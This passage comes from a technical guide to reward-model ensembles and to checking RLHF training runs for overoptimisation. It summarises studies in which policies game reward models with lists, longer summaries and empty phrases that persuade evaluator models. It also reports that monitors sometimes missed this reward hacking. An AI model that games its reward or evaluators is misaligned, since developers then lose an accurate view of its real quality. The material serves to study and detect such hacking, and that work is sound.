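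The minimum also depends on each member's zero point, which comparisons don't determine because they fix only the differences between scores. One member might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. In an ensemble of five, this lowers every answer's mean by 1 and leaves the ranking by mean unchanged. But that member always supplies the minimum, so the other four have no effect on it. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The penalty pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero, which gives all members roughly the same zero point.

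Banerjee and colleagues instead multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its scores, so the policy can move more freely towards answers on which the members agree. In a simulated choice between three options, a policy that didn't use the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice, compared with 0.15% for one that did. The simulated errors averaged zero, so the result doesn't measure the effect of flaws that all members share.

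### Five models that differ only by random seed

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They then trained five much smaller reward models (44 million parameters each in the main experiments) on these labels. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

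They first tested the ensemble without training the policy. The policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score. When scored by the large model, the picked answers were up to about 30% better than a single reward model's picks, or 75% better with the noisy labels. But with noisy labels, answers picked by the mean eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew, which didn't happen with the minimum or the variance rule.

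In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing exploitation took a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

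Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the members disagreed during training. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance of the scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When it trained on the variance rule with noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%, even at $\lambda = 0.1$. The policy had been moving towards answers that only some members overrated, and the variance penalty lowered the reward for those answers.

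The set-up suited ensembles because the large model defined what counted as a good answer, so its biases could not count as errors. Human annotators can have consistent biases, such as the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, and all five ensemble members would learn the same bias.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used mostly human-labelled data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each size, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They compared ensembles whose members came from five pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

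In one test on Reddit summaries, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several candidates. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the picked summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. In reinforcement learning for summaries and helpful dialogue, separately pretrained ensembles again did best and were exploited least often. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

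But no ensemble prevented exploits that its members had in common:

- About half of the answers in the dialogue task became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and vague and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims makes few mistakes.

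The lists are surprising because the comparisons gave no reason to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from the models' training data. They mainly evaluated answers with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble, so it probably shared some of these errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more reward hacking.

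### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

The value of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number $k_{\text{eff}}$ is how many fully independent models would do equally well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, combine this formula with one for disagreement. If the members have no constant offsets from one another, the expected variance among their scores is $\sigma^2 (1-\rho)(k-1)/k$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the two formulas give:

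| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number, 5 members | Effective number, 100 members | Variance among scores, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred members reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 unvisited situations, averaging five members at this correlation reduces the largest error from about 3.2 to 2.5, compared with 1.4 if their errors were independent. The more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that members agree more as their errors become more alike, so a developer who relies on agreement becomes more confident as the ensemble becomes less useful.

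A rule for combining the models' scores cannot, by itself, correct an error that all the models share. If five models each score an answer 3, its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with every model scoring it 2 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that finding an error shared by all the models requires outside evidence of quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

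Adding members doesn't help with a shared error either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models produced independently by the same training procedure. A policy trained on the mean of $n$ such models approaches the performance of one trained on the procedure's average reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster. This helps if the average reward is correct, but if it overrates long answers, a larger ensemble only makes the policy exploit that error more consistently.

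### Different developers, similar mistakes

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote was 77.7% accurate and the best judge 84.2%. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two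 answers, the effective number was 2.0.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger study of multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points on the second leaderboard and sharing a developer added about 7, so most of the agreement remained when the two models had neither in common.

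Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, among 130 models, more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. An ensemble of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than one of weaker models, although each member makes fewer mistakes.

Some of the reported correlations are probably too high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting yes-or-no events correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation reflects chance in the events. Afrin and Shihab show that an imperfect measure of quality also inflates the correlation, because its errors appear in every member's measured error. They estimated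 that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, but they measured quality with another learned model, so the true number could be higher. This objection applies less to Kohli's result, which relies on 100 human labels per pair.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B's answers as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B's as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A reward model built on the policy's own base may overlook the policy's mistakes in the same way. This is a reason to include reward models from other families, but *RewardBench 2* found that reward models built on a different base from the policy's often trained it badly. A developer who mixes families should therefore check that each added reward model can train the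 policy.

### Four evaluators against one policy

These studies measure errors on fixed questions, whereas training steers a policy toward errors that raise its reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

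Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators, which were the policy itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but the collapse still occurred. The policy again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. They tested only the average. Using the minimum might have delayed the collapse if at least one evaluator had kept giving those patterns low scores.

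Outside information worked better than extra evaluators. When a single evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models need five times the memory of one, and each must score every answer the policy writes. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, share everything except the last layer. One language model with 1.3 billion parameters turns the answer into a list of numbers $F(x,y)$, and three linear heads with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ each turn the list into a score. The policy's reward is the lowest of the three:

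$$R(x,y) = \min_i \; w_i \cdot F(x,y).$$

With a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, the shared model worked about as well as three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three. The evidence is limited to one dataset and three seeds per method.

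Taking the minimum matters in this design because the mean of several linear heads is equivalent to a single linear head, $\bar w \cdot F(x,y)$, where $\bar w$ is the average of their weights. The heads also can't disagree about anything that $F$ leaves out. If the shared model represents a sound answer and an exploiting one identically, each head gives both answers the same score.

Separate adapters on one frozen base allow more variety than linear heads because they change the network's inner layers. *Soft Specialists* (2026) explains that they also save memory, since all members share the base and each adds only its own adapter. If each adapter has 1% as many weights as the base, ten members take up 1.1 times the memory of one model instead of ten times. They still take more computation than linear heads, since each adapter changes what the later layers receive. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an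 earlier comparison in which adapters protected better against reward hacking than linear heads.

The choice between such designs may matter less than the model they start from. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles of adapters and of small networks on a shared base model. The base model's size and prior training had the largest effect, and most earlier projects could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. The comparison measures accuracy and calibration on preference data, but does not test how well policies perform when trained on the resulting rewards.

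### Choosing how the members should differ

This table ranks, from least to most independence, the ways to make members differ. No experiment compares them all, so the order is a judgement based on separate results.

| What differs | Independence gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Least: reduces errors due to chance in fine-tuning | Low with a shared base, otherwise one fine-tuning run per member |
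| Training data | Little from resampling the same comparisons, more from new annotators or prompts | One fine-tuning run per member, plus any new labels |
| Time of training | Moderate: reduces errors specific to one stage of the policy | Storing and running old copies |
| Pretrained base | Most, though many errors remain in common | A pretraining run per member, or the use of existing models that may not suit the policy |

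A random resample the same size as the original dataset, drawn with replacement, leaves out about 37% of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data because less data makes each reward model worse. Resampling did help in the grid world of McKinney and colleagues, but biases present throughout the comparisons will appear in every resample.

When the concern is co-adaptation, time of training matters more than its place in the table suggests. Members that differ by seed, or even by pretrained base, can all be trained on data from the same late policy and so have the same gaps in their data. Older copies were trained on an earlier policy's behaviour, which is why averaging past discriminators helped Luo and colleagues train new policies. The benefit should be smaller for preference models that are refit to all comparisons, since the latest model has been trained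 on all the data the older ones had.

For a fixed reward, four or five members that need little compute, with a small KL penalty, are a reasonable default. The minimum or the variance rule is safer than the mean if the labels are noisy or the policy will train for a long time. With cleaner labels and more varied members, the choice of rule seems to matter little. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. They got a correct answer to 12 problems with the mean, and to 13 with either the minimum or a rule that penalised disagreement. With each rule, they got a wrong answer to 31 or 32 problems for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

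The benefit of an ensemble is less clear when the reward models keep training. Coste and colleagues kept theirs fixed and left this question open. Annotators could use disagreement among the models to choose which answers to label next, as Reddy and colleagues did to choose imaginary trajectories. But for language models, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons this way was no better than choosing them at random. Annotators should also label some answers on which all the models agree, because choosing by disagreement will never reveal an error that all the models share.

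## Checking a run while it trains and before its reward is reused

A rising training reward says little about whether a run is going well, because training pushes the policy to raise that number by any means it can find. Developers need a measure of quality that the policy doesn't train on. If they plan to use the reward model again, they also need to know whether it still scores old behaviour correctly. A check of both has four steps:

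1. Reserve some labels and train a second reward model on them.
2. Plot the training reward, the second model's score and the KL divergence together.
3. Have the current reward model score behaviour from earlier checkpoints.
4. Decide whether anyone will reuse the reward, and run a retraining test only if so.

### Step 1: reserve labels for a second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second model only to score the policy's answers during training. This *two-split test* works like a held-out test set. If the first model learned an error from chance patterns in its half of the data, the second probably doesn't share it, so a policy that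 exploits the error gains little on the second model's score.

Bai and colleagues ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the second lower. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained on small reward models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

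The test can't detect an error that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors can come from the annotators' biases or from a common pretrained base. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both of Bai's reward models came from bases with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate the reward hacking. In Eisenstein's experiment, one reward model picked the best of several answers and others scored its choice. Reward models from the same base as the first scored the choice much higher than those from a different base, even though the bases differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. The difference persisted in larger models.

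The second reward model should therefore start from a different base model, preferably one from another model family. Reward models from a different family often train a policy badly, but that matters less here because this one is used only to evaluate the policy.

Reserving half the labels leaves far fewer for training the reward model, and a smaller share may be enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which gives a rough minimum for similar tasks. In an online loop, the developer should reserve part of every round's labels, because a second model trained only on the early policy's outputs will score the later policy's outputs inaccurately, for the same reasons that a fixed reward model does.

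People can also compare saved checkpoints directly. Bai and colleagues consider this the rigorous method, but it is slow and costly. It also takes many comparisons. A win rate based on 500 of them has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a two-point drop from one checkpoint to the next may be chance.

Looking for signs of trouble in the policy's output may not be a reliable substitute for checking against reserved labels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors that worked without such labels, on six runs where the experimenters knew when reward hacking had begun. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often noticed the hacking but dated its start too early or too late. Monitors with a fixed procedure raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving them the training score did not make them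 more accurate on the other three.

### Step 2: plot reward, quality and KL together

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the plot in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another model family, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to 1,000 questions from a different benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for training.

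Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the stronger judge scored the policy lower than it had at step 240. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues look at the direction of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them. A judge that marks every answer ten points too low lowers its whole curve by ten points, but this can't make the curve fall while the other one rises. But a judge's errors may change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers and found that the policy had moved towards repetitive, template-like responses.

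Even a growing gap can be innocent. Suppose the learned score is the true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. Among answers with a learned score of $s$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, true quality rises by half a point for every point of learned reward. The gap between them widens steadily, but the policy keeps improving. As Gao and colleagues note, errors of this kind never make true quality fall. If true quality does fall, the reward model is wrong more systematically about the answers it scores highest.

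The distribution of scores is also worth plotting. Bai and colleagues found that their policy's answers to harmful requests scored near the top of the range that the comparison data covered, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Many of their earlier policies had answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy. Averages can also hide differences between learned and true rewards on the best-scoring answers, which influence training most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* therefore compared the whole distributions of the two rewards. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, including later rounds in which the averages had come closer together.

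### Where the true reward peaks

The most useful horizontal axis for these plots is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured from the starting policy. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the KL divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The learned reward should therefore rise roughly linearly with $d$, as Bai and colleagues found.

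Gao and colleagues fitted curves for the true reward, measured as the gain over the starting policy. For reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers, they found

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

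$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad\qquad a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e \approx 2.72$, or a KL of about 7.4:

| KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

With the same coefficients, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 1$. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about six answers. Real coefficients differ between the two methods, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement.

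The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, a reinforcement learning run that follows the curve gets 95% of the best possible gain if it stops at half the peak's KL, and 92% if it stops at twice the peak's KL. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early.

The developer can estimate the coefficients during a run by dividing each held-out gain by $d$ and plotting the result against $\log d$. If the formula holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope $-b$ and value $a$ at $\log d = 0$. The first two rows of the table give 1.00 and 0.65, so the slope is −0.5 and the predicted peak is again at a KL of 7.4. Real measurements are noisy, so two points are not enough. Very early points are also unreliable, since the formula has an infinite slope at $d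 = 0$ and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

### How far the curves reach

In these experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons in place of humans. A smaller reward model learned from those labels, then stayed fixed while the policy trained on it. The curves therefore describe how a policy exploits a fixed reward model, and don't cover one that changes with the policy.

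Gao and colleagues did work out what repeated rounds would do under two simplifying assumptions, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final true reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

The peak moves to $k$ times the distance, and so to $k^2$ times the KL. In the example, four rounds would move it from a KL of 7.4 to about 118. This estimate is probably too optimistic for some loops and too pessimistic for others, because the coefficients are unlikely to stay constant.

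Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. For best-of-$n$ and similar selection methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point, either a peak or a trough, as selection gets stronger. The proof does not cover a policy whose weights change during training, so a dip in a training run may be temporary.

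Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

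To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest reward model a fit to $\log M$ was almost as good. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of existing answers, but did not train a policy or collect human labels. Their theory also assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which answers to compare. An online loop breaks this assumption because the policy learns from earlier comparisons before it writes the next answers.

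The curves may also not hold for more capable policies. The 2022 version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the trends may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which its own models were too weak to do. When the reward model changes during a run, the fitted curve is best used as a rough forecast, and the decision to stop should be based on the measured held-out score.

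### What KL cannot show

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed but not in what direction. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and the trained policy always writes "Sure". That harmless change gives a KL of 0.69. Suppose instead that the starting model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000 and the trained policy in one out of 100. That change gives a KL of only about 0.036, even though dangerous advice has become a hundred times as common.

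A KL limit that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for another, even a smaller one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained language models of three sizes with a bonus for varied output in place of the usual KL penalty. The KL divergence reached similar values in all three. At that point the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised, but the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not collapse immediately.

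Some loops unintentionally reset KL to zero every round because they start from the previous policy and measure KL from there, even as the total distance from the original model keeps growing. The developer should plot KL from one original model throughout, whatever reference the penalty uses.

Strengthening the KL penalty is a common response to overoptimisation, but it may only slow the run down. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward at a given KL, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

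### Step 3: score old checkpoints with the current reward model

The first two steps examine the current policy, so they can't reveal that a reward model has forgotten how to score earlier ones. A developer can look for this by saving behaviour throughout the run:

1. Save a fixed set of clips or answers from a random policy, from the starting policy and from several checkpoints.
2. Have people, or the true reward where there is one, rank a sample of them.
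3. After each reward update, score the whole set again with the current reward model.
4. Count how often the reward model orders a pair from different checkpoints correctly.

The order of the scores matters more than their values, since a reward model's zero point can shift from one update to the next. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, which is too easy to recognise, so answers from the starting model or a weak model make a better test.

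If the policy has improved but the reward model no longer ranks it above the early checkpoints, the reward model has probably forgotten them. The human rankings show whether the policy has improved. It might be worse than an early checkpoint, in which case a good reward model should rank it lower.

The check should compare checkpoints across the whole sequence with one another, not only with the latest policy. In the running robot example, learned reward C correctly ranked running first, so only a comparison between standing and walking would have revealed its error.

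This procedure is an inference from the argument about forgetting, and no experiment cited here tests it as a routine check on a preference-based reward model. The closest evidence comes from adversarial imitation, in the HalfCheetah experiment where the final discriminator scored poor behaviour above good. Luo and colleagues trained another policy on the true reward, saved its behaviour from every stage, and scored all of it with each saved discriminator. Early discriminators were good at recognising the poor behaviour, unlike the final ones. The experiment covered only one task and used behaviour from a separate policy, but it shows that saved behaviour can expose forgetting.

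A reward model can keep what it learned on earlier tasks. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained an agent on four small grid tasks in sequence while it kept replaying data from all of them. Part of the agent learned to predict the reward. Nijjer measured how much higher its predictions were at moments of success than at moments without reward, then divided this gap at the end of training by the gap just after the task was learned, so a value of 1 means that nothing was lost. On the task that the policy forgot most, the values in three runs were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. The result supports keeping old data in the training batches, although a preference model might behave differently because this agent learned from true rewards rather than comparisons.

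A reward model can pass this check and still be wrong about behaviour that no checkpoint showed, such as the robot's rolling over. But the check requires only some scoring and a few labels, so it makes sense to run it before any that take more work.

### Step 4: decide whether anyone will reuse the reward

A developer who plans to keep the policy and discard the reward model needs only the first two steps and a final test of the policy, either by people or against the true goal. The reward model's forgetting then matters only if it harms the current policy, for example if the policy returns to an old behaviour that the reward model no longer penalises.

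A retraining test is worth running when the reward model will be used in another training run. For example, a developer might want to publish it for others to use, or to restart the policy from an early checkpoint after a failed run. The test takes several complete training runs on the frozen reward, so if the reward model fails the checkpoint check, the developer should repair it before running the test.

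The new policies should start from the weakest policy that anyone will train on the reward. For a robot, that may be a policy with random weights, but for a language model it is usually the supervised starting model. The second reward model from step 1 can be used to track their progress, since a new policy may find exploits that the original policy never tried. People should still judge the final answers, because the second model was not trained on those exploits either.

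### Warning signs and first responses

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the second model's score falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Return to the checkpoint with the best held-out score, then label recent answers and update the reward model |
| Both scores rise, but people prefer earlier checkpoints | Both reward models share an error | Label the answers that people reject, and build the second model on another base |
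| Training reward jumps towards its maximum, as with *Cooper*'s fixed reward | The policy has found an exploit, or the judge approves everything | Pause the run and read the highest-scoring answers |
| Answers get shorter, or one phrase spreads | A style exploit, or drift in shared weights | Test quality on new problems, and try separate weights if the models share them |
| Many answers look unusual to a detector like InfoRM's, or score above nearly all the labelled data | The reward model is extrapolating | Have people label a sample of these answers |
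| KL rises while both scores stay flat | The policy is changing in ways that don't affect the reward | Read a sample of answers, then lower the learning rate |
| Reward and quality both stay low from the start | Neither model is learning | Add demonstrations or more varied behaviour to compare |
| Early checkpoints outrank the current policy | The reward model has forgotten them, or the policy has got worse | Have people compare the two, and if the policy is better, put early comparisons back into training |
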